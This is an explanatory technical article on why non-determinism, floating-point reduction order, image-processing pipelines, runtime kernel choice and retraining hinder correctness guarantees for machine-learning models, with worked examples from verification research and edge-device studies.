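# Non-determinism and probabilistic behaviour in machine-learning models as obstacles to guaranteeing correct execution

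## What an execution guarantee is and why a learned model falls outside it

An execution guarantee is an assurance, given before a program runs, that its run will satisfy a stated condition. The condition may be as modest as never writing outside the program's own memory, or it may cover everything the program does. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s how to give such assurances for conventional software by mathematical proof, and they have given very strong ones for a few small, expensive programs. A machine-learning model is also a program that runs on ordinary processors, and engineers want to use it in cars, aircraft and medical devices, where a guarantee would matter most. But the established methods work poorly on it, for reasons that range from how people state its task to how the processor rounds numbers.

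### Guarantees for conventional software

The basic form of a guarantee dates from 1969, when the computer scientist Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote it as P {Q} R. This means that if the precondition P holds before program Q starts, the postcondition R holds when Q finishes. Hoare's example is a program that divides a whole number x by another, y, through repeated subtraction. It sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0. Then, as long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 as q goes from 0 to 3. The postcondition is that r is smaller than y and x = r + y × q.

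In the proof, the equation x = r + y × q holds at the start because r is then x and q is 0. Each pass through the loop subtracts y from r and adds y to the product y × q, so the equation still holds. The loop stops only once r is smaller than y. The result therefore covers every pair of non-negative whole numbers, far more than anyone could test. Hoare added the condition that the program must finish, and this one would run forever if y were 0. Testing gives a weaker assurance because it covers only the inputs somebody thought of. But testers need a postcondition just as much as provers do, because they can't check an output without a statement of what it should be.

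A proof like Hoare's concerns the text of the program, while the processor executes machine code. The compiler therefore has to preserve the program's meaning when it translates the text into machine code, and ordinary compilers sometimes fail to. One team tested compilers on randomly generated C programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that rules such bugs out. According to its manual, whenever CompCert produces code without reporting an error, the code's observable behaviour matches or improves on one of the behaviours that the source program allows. Anything an engineer has proved about all behaviours of the source then also holds for the compiled code. The same team spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and could not get its development version to produce wrong code.

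The standard example of a whole system with such a proof is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which program may access which memory). Its developers have proved that the C code behaves exactly as specified and, in some configurations, that the binary does too. They report no functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code around it, including the boot code. This contrast is fairly good evidence that the proof kept defects out of the verified code and that careful programming alone would not have done so.

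Even this guarantee is conditional. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, it holds only if the hardware works as its formal model predicts and nobody has tampered with it, the roughly 340 lines of hand-written assembly on ARM processors are correct, and the boot code has loaded the kernel properly. If a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, the proof no longer applies.

Conventional software is not always deterministic either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a hundred processor cores each adding a number to one shared total, where the order of the additions can depend on which core finishes first. Hoare listed real-number arithmetic and parallel execution among the areas his rules did not yet cover. The wording "one of the allowed" in CompCert's theorem leaves room for source programs with several permitted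 behaviours. Conventional software therefore differs from learned models in having a postcondition loose enough to admit every permitted run and still tight enough to be useful, rather than in being predictable. For example, a parallel sum may differ slightly from run to run and still satisfy "within one millionth of the true total".

### Three separate questions

When people ask whether a program executed correctly, they may be asking any of three things.

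Execution integrity means that the computation used the intended program, model and input, without tampering. Bitwise determinism means that the same input and settings always give the same output, down to the last bit. Functional correctness means that the output is the one the specification requires for that input.

A system can have some of correctness, repeatability and integrity without having all three. A classifier that labels every photograph "cat" is perfectly repeatable but usually wrong. A route planner that returns either of two equally short routes is always right, though its answer may vary between runs. If somebody swaps the model file on a device, its results may still be repeatable even though nobody approved the model it is running. The seL4 developers prove correctness but assume integrity, since they take it as given that the hardware has not been tampered with and the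 kernel has been loaded properly.

A learned model has trouble with all three, and the trouble with correctness goes deepest.

### A task specified by examples

Most of the models at issue here are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers (the weights), adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) presents two tiny networks of the same shape. One has only 1, −1 and 0 as weights, and a reader can check by hand that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. Given 3 and 2, it returns 3.049; given 4 and 9, it returns 9.026. It seems to approximate the same function, but nobody could tell that from the weights. Real networks can have millions of weights or more, and no programmer writes them. Training adjusts them automatically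 until the outputs fit a collection of examples.

Bollig's two networks can still be judged, because "the larger of the two inputs" is a valid postcondition. By that standard the second network is wrong, though only slightly. Finding pedestrians in a camera image is harder to specify. ISO 26262, the safety standard for software in road vehicles, presumes that engineers can fully specify each component and check every refinement against the specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) uses pedestrian detection to show where that presumption fails. Some partial rules exist, such as that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, which a developer can use to filter out false detections. But rules seem to capture categories like "pedestrian" only in part, and examples have to supply the rest.

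*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) treats a further difficulty as a problem of vocabulary. A logical specification needs names for things and properties, but the input to a detector is an array of pixels, and no pixel or simple combination of pixels corresponds to "leg" or "upright". Even someone with a flawless verbal definition of a pedestrian would have no way to apply it to the input. The paper discusses describing a pedestrian as an arrangement of body parts and detecting the parts. This helps somewhat, but finding a leg in an image is itself a recognition task, so the developer still has to collect examples of legs.

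Bollig observes that if people could write down when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat, they would probably not need the network. Developers use learning for precisely the tasks they cannot specify, so more diligent engineering would not supply the missing postcondition.

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau et al., 2021) gives the example of an aircraft function that detects runways. No text or model can describe every way a runway may look under every combination of weather, light and sensor error, so the developer collects millions of images in the hope that they will complete the requirements. Certified avionics software must also be traceable, which means that an auditor can follow each line of code back to a requirement and each requirement forward to its code. Trained weights cannot be traced to any requirement, so an auditor who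 reads them can neither confirm that the intended function is complete nor rule out unintended behaviour. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), from an industrial working group, treats some error as built in. It says that because learning is statistical, a learned component's results will generally be "erroneous", and the designer must deal with the consequences.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out that unit tests and modular design, like proofs, depend on specifications. Without a specification for a pedestrian detector, an engineer who builds automatic braking on top of it cannot know what the braking code may assume about it. Some partial properties can still be specified. For example, engineers can state precisely, and sometimes prove, that small changes to an image do not change its label, without defining what a pedestrian is.

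### Scores, sampling, temperature and seeds

Inference, which means running a trained model on an input, produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible class rather than a direct answer. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1, using the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Darvishi (2026), in *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices*, gives the output of a small gesture recogniser as 0.9143 for a left-right movement, 0.0581 for a circle, 0.0244 for idle and 0.0032 for up-down. These are normalised scores, and although they look like probabilities, nothing in the formula ensures that 91 out of 100 such readings really are left-right movements. The developer has to add a decision rule, for instance to act on "left-right" above 0.5 and on "circle" only above 0.8. Because that rule is ordinary code, the developer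 can prove that the device acts on "circle" only when the score exceeds 0.8, but the proof does not establish that the user's hand drew a circle.

A language model repeats this step to build text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary at each step. Under greedy choice, the software takes the token with the highest logit. Under sampling, it draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick lower-ranked tokens. The software divides all logits by the temperature before it applies softmax. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent at temperature 1, and 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 100 per cent.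 Division by zero is undefined, so software treats a temperature of zero as a request for greedy choice.

The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed would therefore seem to give a user repeatable text.

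In practice neither is enough. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran language models with greedy choice and identical prompts and got different responses when they changed the type of graphics processor (GPU), the number of GPUs or the number of requests in a batch. In one of their examples, two runs produced the same text up to the point where one gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while the other gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Greedy choice therefore picked a different word in each run, and because every chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, the two texts could keep differing from there.

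A fixed seed does not help with this. To sample a token, the software in effect divides the line from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each token and as long as that token's probability, then picks the token whose stretch contains a random number. The seed fixes the random number, but if the boundaries between the stretches have moved, the same number can fall on a different token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) states that setting the temperature to zero, fixing the seed and processing one request at a time still does not guarantee consistent output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the reason for the variation at temperature zero as "not stochastic, but numerical".

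### Randomness by design and non-determinism by accident

*Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) distinguishes "non-deterministic" from "stochastic". In the paper's terms, a process is non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and stochastic if probability theory can also describe its outcomes. Every stochastic process is therefore non-deterministic, but a non-deterministic process need not be stochastic.

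Sampling at temperature 1 is stochastic by design. In the three-token example, the leading token appears in 66.5 per cent of draws, and one can calculate how many draws are needed to see all three tokens with a given confidence. Other variation comes from the implementation. To save time, the widely used software library PyTorch, for instance, makes choices about how to execute code while it is running, and these choices follow no known distribution. Cooper and colleagues write that one can still apply statistics to the results, but without any assurance that the conclusions are sound. Measurement is still worthwhile, and they recommend looking at the whole spread of possible outcomes. But a hundred repeat runs describe only the hardware, software version and workload at the time, and an update the next day may change the results.

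Non-determinism also occurs when a finished model runs, not only in training, where their account places it. They are right that the finished model is mathematically a deterministic function, which always gives the same output for the same input. But when Yuan and colleagues ran finished models with fixed weights, the outputs still varied because of the way the arithmetic was executed.

### Why the order of a sum matters

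Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. After each operation, the machine rounds the result to that number of digits. In a three-digit decimal format that Thinking Machines uses for illustration, the exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which is rounded to 1250.

Because of rounding, a calculation with the same three numbers can give different answers depending on where the brackets go. The usual 64-bit format holds about 16 significant decimal digits, and the numbers it can represent near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart. In (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, the machine therefore rounds 0.1 + 10²⁰ to 10²⁰, and subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0. In 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰), it first computes 10²⁰ − 10²⁰, which is exactly 0, and then adds 0.1 to get 0.1.

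The rule that fails here is associativity: (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). It is one of the axioms from which Hoare derived the division proof. The rule holds for the whole numbers in that proof but not for floating-point numbers, so a proof about floating-point arithmetic cannot rely on it.

The order of addition can change the result even without numbers as large as 10²⁰. Many networks run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it instead adds each small number to 1 in turn, the total stays at 1 because each is less than half the gap.

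A neural network consists largely of such sums. In Bollig's notation, a layer computes zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ, so each output is a constant plus a sum of products of weights and inputs. Large models add up thousands of products for each output, over many layers. Computer scientists call combining many numbers into one a reduction, and the sequence of additions the reduction order. The formula doesn't specify this order, because it makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the machine has to add in some order. To add eight numbers, a simple processor may go from left to right, while a processor that can do four additions at once may add them in pairs and then combine the four partial sums. Both orders follow the formula, but they may round differently. Thinking Machines added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

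The model's designer usually does not choose the reduction order. Software libraries contain many kernels, which here are low-level routines that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a given processor (unrelated to the operating-system kernel above). When the program runs, the library inspects the hardware and selects a suitable kernel. The reduction order therefore depends on both the hardware and the library's selection rules, as *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) explains, and it may change when a model moves from one phone to another.

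In language models, the order of additions changes mainly because of changes in the hardware, the library or the number of other requests on a server. A popular explanation, which Yuan and colleagues give in roughly these terms, is that thousands of parallel threads race each other and change the order at random. The evidence is against this as the main cause. Thinking Machines point out that a GPU which repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time, and that running a language model normally involves no step in which cores race to add to a shared total. The variation is therefore easier to control than a true race would be, since engineers can in principle hold the conditions fixed.

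Using integers also avoids the problem, because integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the space provided, so the order doesn't matter. Quantisation stores and computes a model's numbers as small integers, often of eight bits (INT8), which allow 256 different values. The developer picks a step size, say 0.02, and stores a weight of 0.137 as the integer 7, which stands for 0.14. This also saves memory and energy, which is the main reason small devices use it. Rounding still happens, but outside the sums. The developer rounds the weights once, at conversion, so the device runs a slightly different network from the one that was trained. On every run the device typically also rounds the inputs to eight bits, and it rounds each layer's finished sums when it scales them back to eight bits for the next layer. Darvishi therefore asks developers to validate the model again after quantising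 it.

### Retraining yields a different program

Rounding also affects training, where the differences it causes can grow. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) compared networks trained identically, except that the starting value of one randomly chosen first-layer weight was changed by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The trained networks varied in performance roughly as much as they did under any other source of randomness, in both image classification and language modelling.

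Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested when this sensitivity arises. They trained a network up to some point, made two copies, disturbed one slightly and trained both to the end under identical conditions, with all other randomness held fixed. Early in training, disturbing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but later the same disturbance was not. Networks that had already been trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable, though how stable depended heavily on the task. A company that lightly adapts an existing model is thus less exposed to this sensitivity than one that trains from scratch.

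Training can produce different models even when its starting conditions are fixed. *From Acting to Learning* (2026), a study of agents that learn from selected experience, repeated four training runs with the same starting point, recipe and physical GPUs. All four gave different weights, and success rates moved by up to 4.7 points. Two stored models that were re-run without retraining each reproduced their recorded success and number of steps. Cooper and colleagues report an experiment by other researchers in which models from identical training procedures, with the same random seed, differed by up to 12.6 per cent on measures of fairness. In some cases, one model met a US legal threshold that another identically trained model did not.

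Kwok and colleagues trained their networks to similar levels of performance, and average accuracy may well carry over from one training run to the next. But behaviour on a particular input or for a particular group of people need not carry over, and guarantees tend to be about such particular cases. Recompiling a verified program with a verified compiler produces code that satisfies the same theorem, whereas retraining a model on the same data produces a new program. Engineers then have to repeat any test or proof, because the earlier evidence applies only to the old weights and not to the training procedure.

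### Checking which computation ran

Failures of exact repetition also make execution integrity harder to check, although the two questions are separate. Anyone who holds a weights file can verify it by comparing digital fingerprints, but it is much harder to establish that a remote server or a phone actually used that file for a given answer. For a deterministic program, the obvious check is to run it again elsewhere and compare outputs. With a model, an honest second run on other hardware may differ in the last digits, or in a whole paragraph if a near-tie between possible next tokens went the other way, so a mismatch no longer proves tampering. The checker can accept small differences, but someone who has secretly substituted a cheaper model can also exploit whatever margin honest rounding needs.

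Researchers and engineers disagree about what to guarantee in place of the missing postcondition. Some want to control the order of every sum so that each run gives identical bits. Others let the bits vary, calculate how much two correct runs can differ, and treat any larger difference as a fault. Formal verification researchers prove selected properties of the network, such as that its label stays the same under small changes to the image. Researchers who take a statistical approach test the model on samples and state, with a given confidence, how often it will fail. Many safety engineers would leave the model without a guarantee and build a surrounding system that stays safe when the model is wrong.

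## How edge hardware and software change a model's output

An edge device is a phone, vehicle computer, single-board computer or microcontroller that runs a model locally instead of sending the data to a server. Developers often ship the same weights file to devices with different cameras, processors and operating systems. If the model labels photographs, the device captures an image with its sensor, processes it, compresses it into a file, decodes it and resizes it before the network runs. The network's output then also depends on how it rounds and the order in which it adds numbers. On phones, most of the variation that researchers have measured arises before the network runs.

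### From the sensor to the image file

A typical camera sensor measures only one colour at each pixel. The image signal processor, which may be a chip or a program, fills in the other two and removes noise. It also corrects the colours so that white paper looks white under yellow light (white balance), adjusts brightness and contrast (tone), and compresses the picture into a file. Each manufacturer does this differently, and app developers can rarely see or change the whole process.

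In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how a classifier's output varies across devices. They mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room, displayed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and photographed them with every phone from five angles. The same copy of MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, then labelled all the photographs. Between 14 and 17 per cent of the pictures were unstable, meaning that the label was right for at least one phone and clearly wrong for at least one other.

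Accuracy hardly differed between the phones, staying between 59 and 64 per cent. Because accuracy is an average, it can stay the same even if the model fails on different pictures from each phone, as long as the number of failures is equal. A developer who checks a new device by comparing accuracy will therefore miss most of the change. A picture counts as unstable if even one phone's result differs from the others, so the instability figure tends to rise with the number of phones and is not the rate at which two given phones produce different results. Results can also vary on a single phone. The model gave the labels "bubble" and "water bottle" to two photographs that a Samsung phone took a second apart, without anyone touching it. But Cidon and colleagues found much less instability within one phone model than between phone models.

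To find the causes, they varied one step at a time.

| What varied | What stayed the same | Unstable pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Five whole phones | Picture on the screen, angle, lighting | 14–17% |
| JPEG quality (three settings) | Raw sensor image | 7.6% |
| File format (four formats) | Raw sensor image | 9.7% |
| Image-processing program (two programs) | Raw sensor image | 14.1% |
| Processor and operating system (a different set of five phones) | Image file | 0.64% |

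The rows can't be added together, because more than one step may make the same picture unstable. The image-processing row comes from two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Photoshop, which stood in for the phones' closed software. It shows that processing alone can cause as much instability as the whole phone, though real phones may differ by more or less than those two programs.

In the last row's test, five phones with five different chips labelled the same image files. They disagreed only slightly, with a Huawei and a Xiaomi phone differing from the other three. The researchers compared digital fingerprints of the decoded pictures and found that these two phones had decoded the JPEG files into slightly different pixels. When they repeated the test with PNG files, which store exact pixel values, the instability fell to zero, which suggests that JPEG decoding caused the disagreement, not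 the processors.

Nobody seems to have repeated this study exactly. Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) came closest in *HeteroSwitch*. They photographed a monitor in a dark room with nine phones, three each from Samsung, LG and Google, then trained a classifier on one phone's images and tested it on the others'. Accuracy always fell, by 1.0 per cent between two similar Google phones, by 50.7 per cent in the worst pairing and by 19.4 per cent on average. They were studying federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model without handing over their photographs, so they measured how well a model works on a phone it was not trained for. Cidon and colleagues had instead compared one general-purpose model's answers across phones. Both studies suggest that image processing is a large source of these differences. In a separate test with simulated processing, Kim and colleagues found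 that leaving out white balance lowered accuracy by 56.0 per cent and leaving out tone correction lowered it by 49.2 per cent, although no ordinary phone camera would omit either step entirely.

The two studies' results on raw images appear to conflict. Cidon and colleagues converted raw images from two phones with the same program and got about 11.5 per cent less instability than with the phones' own files. Kim and colleagues trained and tested on unprocessed raw data, and the average losses grew to between 32 and 56 per cent. This may be because processing evens out some differences between sensors, even though it adds others. If so, a developer benefits from using the same conversion for every phone, not from raw data itself.

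*Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reports a milder effect in photographs of thirteen classes of waste taken with two phones. Accuracy differed between the phones by at most 3.6 points in eleven classes, and the paper attributes the larger gaps, for mango and potato peel, to those objects being harder to recognise. This is consistent with the earlier work, because the paper compares accuracy, and Cidon's phones also had similar accuracy. Newer cameras have not removed the problem. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026), a study of measuring cloudy water by phone, lists software updates among the possible causes of differences and warns that success on one phone does not establish performance on another. If an update can change the processing, earlier test results may no longer hold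 for the same phone.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, reduces instability considerably. Cidon and colleagues paired each Samsung photograph with a second version, such as an iPhone photograph of the same picture or an artificially distorted copy. They then minimised L = L₀ + αLₛ, where L₀ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, Lₛ measures how differently the network responds to the two versions, and α sets how much that difference counts. They report that instability fell by up to about 75 per cent, apparently relative to the untouched model, which was unstable on around 15 per cent of pictures. Fine-tuning on Samsung photographs alone reduced instability between the two phones to 7.2 per cent, and the best version with the added penalty reduced it to 3.9 per cent. Ten iPhone photographs per class did nearly as well as the full set (4.2 per cent), and artificial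 distortions, which need no second phone, reached 4.5 per cent. The test used the same five kinds of object as the training.

Developers often go further and train separately for each device, according to *Perceiving Better Moments* (2026), a study of software that improves phone photographs. That is practical for a manufacturer with a few cameras, but less so for an app that must run on any phone. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) argues that engineers should treat the input pipeline as part of the model's execution environment. It applies the same argument to microphones, where a sound codec may cut off loud peaks or a runtime may convert the sample format without the developer requesting it. The phone evidence supports including the pipeline, because an execution guarantee that starts at the network's input omits the part of the device that changes labels most often.

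### Decoding and resizing

A JPEG file stores the strengths of wave patterns in small blocks of the picture, and a decoder adds the patterns together to recover the pixels. Some software libraries use a faster approximation of this step, which produces slightly different pixels. Many hardware decoders also output pictures in a format that separates brightness from colour, and converting this to the red, green and blue values that most networks expect is also inexact.

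The software then resizes the picture to the fixed size the network needs, often 224 by 224 pixels. The nearest-neighbour method copies the closest known pixel, while the bilinear method averages the four surrounding pixels, weighted by distance. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment, tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, after training it with the Pillow library's bilinear method. Accuracy was 76.6 per cent when the test used the same method, 75.3 per cent with the bilinear method of another library, OpenCV, and 72.2 per cent with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method. Accuracy can therefore differ by more than a percentage point between libraries that both meet a specification naming only "bilinear resizing".

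Small models lost the most accuracy. A network designed for a microcontroller with 320 kilobytes of memory lost 4.0 points on average across the resizing methods and 9.3 points with the worst one. Larger models of the same family generally lost less. Converting ResNet-50 from 32-bit floating point to INT8 lowered its accuracy by 0.06 points, so the resizing code matters more for accuracy than the number format. Because accuracy is an average, the share of pictures whose label changed must be at least as large as these losses.

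Some mismatches come from different conventions. A pooling layer shrinks its input, and when the size does not divide evenly, the software must round the output size up or down. Hardware vendors support different rounding conventions, and running ResNet-50 with the wrong one lowered its score by 1.2 points. *Scalpel* (2025), which tests deep-learning software for vehicles, also traces inconsistent outputs to mismatched implementations, precision errors and randomness. For instance, parameters may not match when an engineer converts a model from one framework to another.

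*SysNoise* partly reduces the effect of differences in the input steps by switching at random between resizing methods during training. ResNet-50 trained this way scored between 75.8 and 76.4 per cent under all six methods tested. Shipping the resizing code with the model is simpler, but it does not help where the decoder is part of the chip.

### How the runtime chooses its kernels

Even when two devices hold identical pixels, the runtime on each (the program that loads a model and carries out its operations) chooses its kernels based on which special instructions the processor supports.

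The most important of these are vector instructions, which do the same operation on several numbers at once. A 128-bit vector holds four 32-bit floating-point numbers, a 256-bit vector eight and a 512-bit vector sixteen. One processor may therefore add up 32 products in four running totals and another in eight, which changes the reduction order. Some kernels also use an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two.

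Some runtimes also let the developer choose between sets of kernels. Microsoft's widely used ONNX Runtime calls these sets execution providers. Its default provider for ordinary processors is "CPU", and one alternative is XNNPACK, Google's library of fast kernels.

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, studied this variation by running three trained image classifiers on 75 platforms with the same version of TensorFlow and the same inputs. They grouped platforms with identical outputs into equivalence classes, so a model that ran identically everywhere would have a single class. They measured how far apart two classes are by their remaining precision, which they defined as the number of leading mantissa bits that agree before the first difference. The mantissa is the part of a floating-point number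 that holds its significant digits. If two mantissas begin 1.01101 and 1.01110, the first three bits after the point agree and the remaining precision is 3. The maximum for 32-bit numbers is 23. For a list of outputs, the researchers used the lowest remaining precision of any output.

A low remaining precision shows that two results differ, but it is a poor estimate of how much. Two numbers just below and just above a round value can be extremely close yet share almost no leading bits, as 0.9999 and 1.0000 share no digits in decimal.

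The 75 platforms gave up to 26 different outputs for the same model and input. In the original tables, 64 of the platforms ran the model on x86 processors, the family used in most PCs and servers, and fell into 3 to 16 classes of output, depending on the model. The other 11 ran it on GPUs and fell into 8 to 10 classes. The 26 is the sum of the two maxima, but later work, including the ARM study below, describes it as 26 classes on 75 x86 platforms. The distinction matters for edge devices because every x86 processor repeated its own output exactly, while 39 of the 99 GPU results varied between runs.

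Vector width explained most of the classes among two-core processors, but the number of cores also had an effect. The nine processor designs in one comparison formed five classes with two cores but only three with sixteen or more. Schlögl and colleagues explain that as more cores share a task, each core's portion becomes too small for the widest vectors, so newer processors use the same narrower instructions as older ones. Two computers with the same processor design can therefore produce different results if one has more cores. A developer who wants identical results has to keep both the number of cores in use and the software version the same.

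### Four Raspberry Pis

Those processors were all x86, whereas most phones and small boards use ARM processors. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Sebastián Cruz Romero and Shenied Maldonado Guerra of Capicú Technologies test whether the same splitting happens on ARM. They used four Raspberry Pi single-board computers with three processor designs, and a small 12-layer network that sorts tiny pictures into ten classes with 63.4 per cent accuracy. After checking that every board had received identical input, they ran 1,000 pictures through the network on each board and compared fingerprints of the outputs.

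Under the default CPU execution provider, all four boards gave bit-identical outputs in 32-bit floating point. On the newest board, the Pi 5, switching only the provider from CPU to XNNPACK changed all 1,000 floating-point outputs but none of the predicted labels. The remaining precision averaged 14.97 of 23 bits and ranged from 3 to 20. In INT8, the outputs were bit-identical on all four boards and under both providers.

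The floating-point agreement between boards may depend on their all running the same kernels. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra note that the ARM package for a neighbouring version of ONNX Runtime uses general kernels and does not select among them by processor. If the same is true of the versions they tested, the four boards executed the same additions in the same order. The agreement is still useful to anyone who uses this package, but it is little evidence of whether outputs would match on ARM processors that run different floating-point kernels.

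They also found that the configuration a developer requests may not be the one that runs. When they requested XNNPACK in one version of ONNX Runtime, the runtime accepted the request without an error, but the record of each run showed the CPU provider. This was a small failure of execution integrity with no attacker involved, and it meant that their planned comparison of two providers compared one provider with itself. They discarded the results and now advise developers to read the provider from the record of the actual run, since the session's list of providers may be wrong.

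### Two conditions for identical INT8 results

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra explain the INT8 result by how their model rounds values between layers. The model uses a format that, according to ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models*, inserts two steps between the original operations. The first step rounds each value to an 8-bit integer, and the second converts it back with the formula value = scale × (integer − zero point). Every value then lies on a grid of at most 256 evenly spaced numbers. They argue that a layer gives identical outputs under both providers if its inputs lie on such a grid, and that rounding at every layer boundary puts the values back on a grid before the next layer uses them.

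To test this, they compared the two providers layer by layer on 50 pictures. In the plain floating-point network, the outputs differed from the first layer, where the average remaining precision was 2.56 bits. Inserting the rounding pair only at the input made the first layer identical, but precision fell to 8.70 bits at the next convolution (a layer that slides a small set of weights across the picture). With the pair at every boundary, all layers were identical.

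The second part of the explanation fits these results well, but the first part can't be right as worded. The test pictures consist of whole numbers from 0 to 255, which the researchers had divided by 255. The values therefore already lay on an even grid, and the inserted pair rounded them to a grid with practically the same spacing, 0.003922. Yet the first layer's outputs differed without the pair and agreed with it. The pair probably changed which kernel the runtime used for that layer. The researchers suspect something similar for the full INT8 network, where the runtime may recognise the pattern and send the layer to an integer-only kernel. They leave tracing the runtime's choices, which would confirm this, to later work.

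A second experiment supports the integer explanation more firmly. The researchers ran two networks of practical size, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, in INT8 under another runtime, TensorFlow Lite, on the Pi 5 and the older Pi 4. The Pi 5 has an instruction that multiplies four pairs of bytes and adds the products to a 32-bit total in one step, while the Pi 4 needs several instructions to do this. The timings suggest that the boards ran different kernels, since INT8 made ResNet50V2 about five times as fast as floating point on the Pi 5 but made almost no difference on the Pi 4. Even so, the two boards produced identical outputs for all 500 pictures tested. To check whether rounding between layers had hidden any differences, the researchers also compared every intermediate result they could extract for 50 of the pictures, 109 lists of numbers in one network and 156 in the other, and found that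 they all matched.

### Why integer sums agree and where they stop

A signed byte runs from −128 to 127, so the product of two signed bytes is at most 128 × 128 = 16,384, or 2¹⁴, in size. A signed 32-bit total can reach 2³¹ − 1. Since 2³¹ / 2¹⁴ = 2¹⁷ = 131,072, a sum of up to 131,071 products always fits. XNNPACK excludes −128 as a weight, which lowers the largest product to 16,256 and leaves room for slightly more. The widest layer in the two practical networks has 2,048 channels, and a window of 3 × 3 pixels across all of them would need 18,432 products. Every partial sum therefore fits, so the order of addition doesn't change the result.

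A sum with too many terms would wrap round from the largest representable number to the smallest. The wrapped result doesn't depend on the order of addition, so different ARM devices would still produce the same total, but it would be wrong.

Some x86 processors behave differently because their kernels save time by using an instruction called PMADDUBSW (VPMADDUBSW in its newer form). It multiplies two pairs of bytes, one unsigned and one signed in each pair, and stores the sum of the two products in 16 bits. If the sum is above 32,767 or below −32,768, the instruction returns the nearer of those limits, which is called saturation. Intel gives the example 255 × 127 + 255 × 127, which should be 64,770 but comes out as 32,767.

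Saturation makes the order of addition matter again. Suppose an instruction adds products in pairs and clips each sum to the 16-bit range, −32,768 to 32,767. Two of the products are 255 × 127 = 32,385 and two are 255 × (−128) = −32,640, so the true total is −510. If the instruction pairs each positive product with a negative one, both sums are −255 and the total is correct. If it pairs the two positive products and the two negative ones, it clips 64,770 to 32,767 and −65,280 to −32,768, and the total is −1.

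Newer Intel processors have an instruction, VPDPBUSD, that avoids saturation by adding four products directly into 32 bits. Older processors can use an exact method, but Intel says it is half as fast. Developers can also restrict the weights to seven bits so that the sums fit. For convolutions of signed bytes, Intel's library halves the weights on older processors and scales the result back, which prevents the overflow but adds a small rounding error that newer processors don't have. The same INT8 model can therefore give different results on two generations of Intel processor, with or without this workaround. ONNX Runtime's documentation says that saturation is generally not a big issue for the final result, and that ARM processors don't have the problem. OpenVINO's *Saturation (overflow) Issue Workaround*, now marked as deprecated, says the only way to detect the problem is to run the model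 on both kinds of processor, and treats a difference in accuracy of more than 1 per cent as the main warning sign.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra go too far when they use this instruction to reconcile their result with that of Schlögl and colleagues. The models in the x86 study ran in floating point, which doesn't use an instruction for multiplying bytes, and Schlögl and colleagues mention that conversion to integers reportedly removes all deviations. Neither team measured INT8 on x86 in these experiments. The manufacturers' documentation and the arithmetic above are strong enough grounds to expect a difference between ARM and x86, but they don't show how often it occurs in practice.

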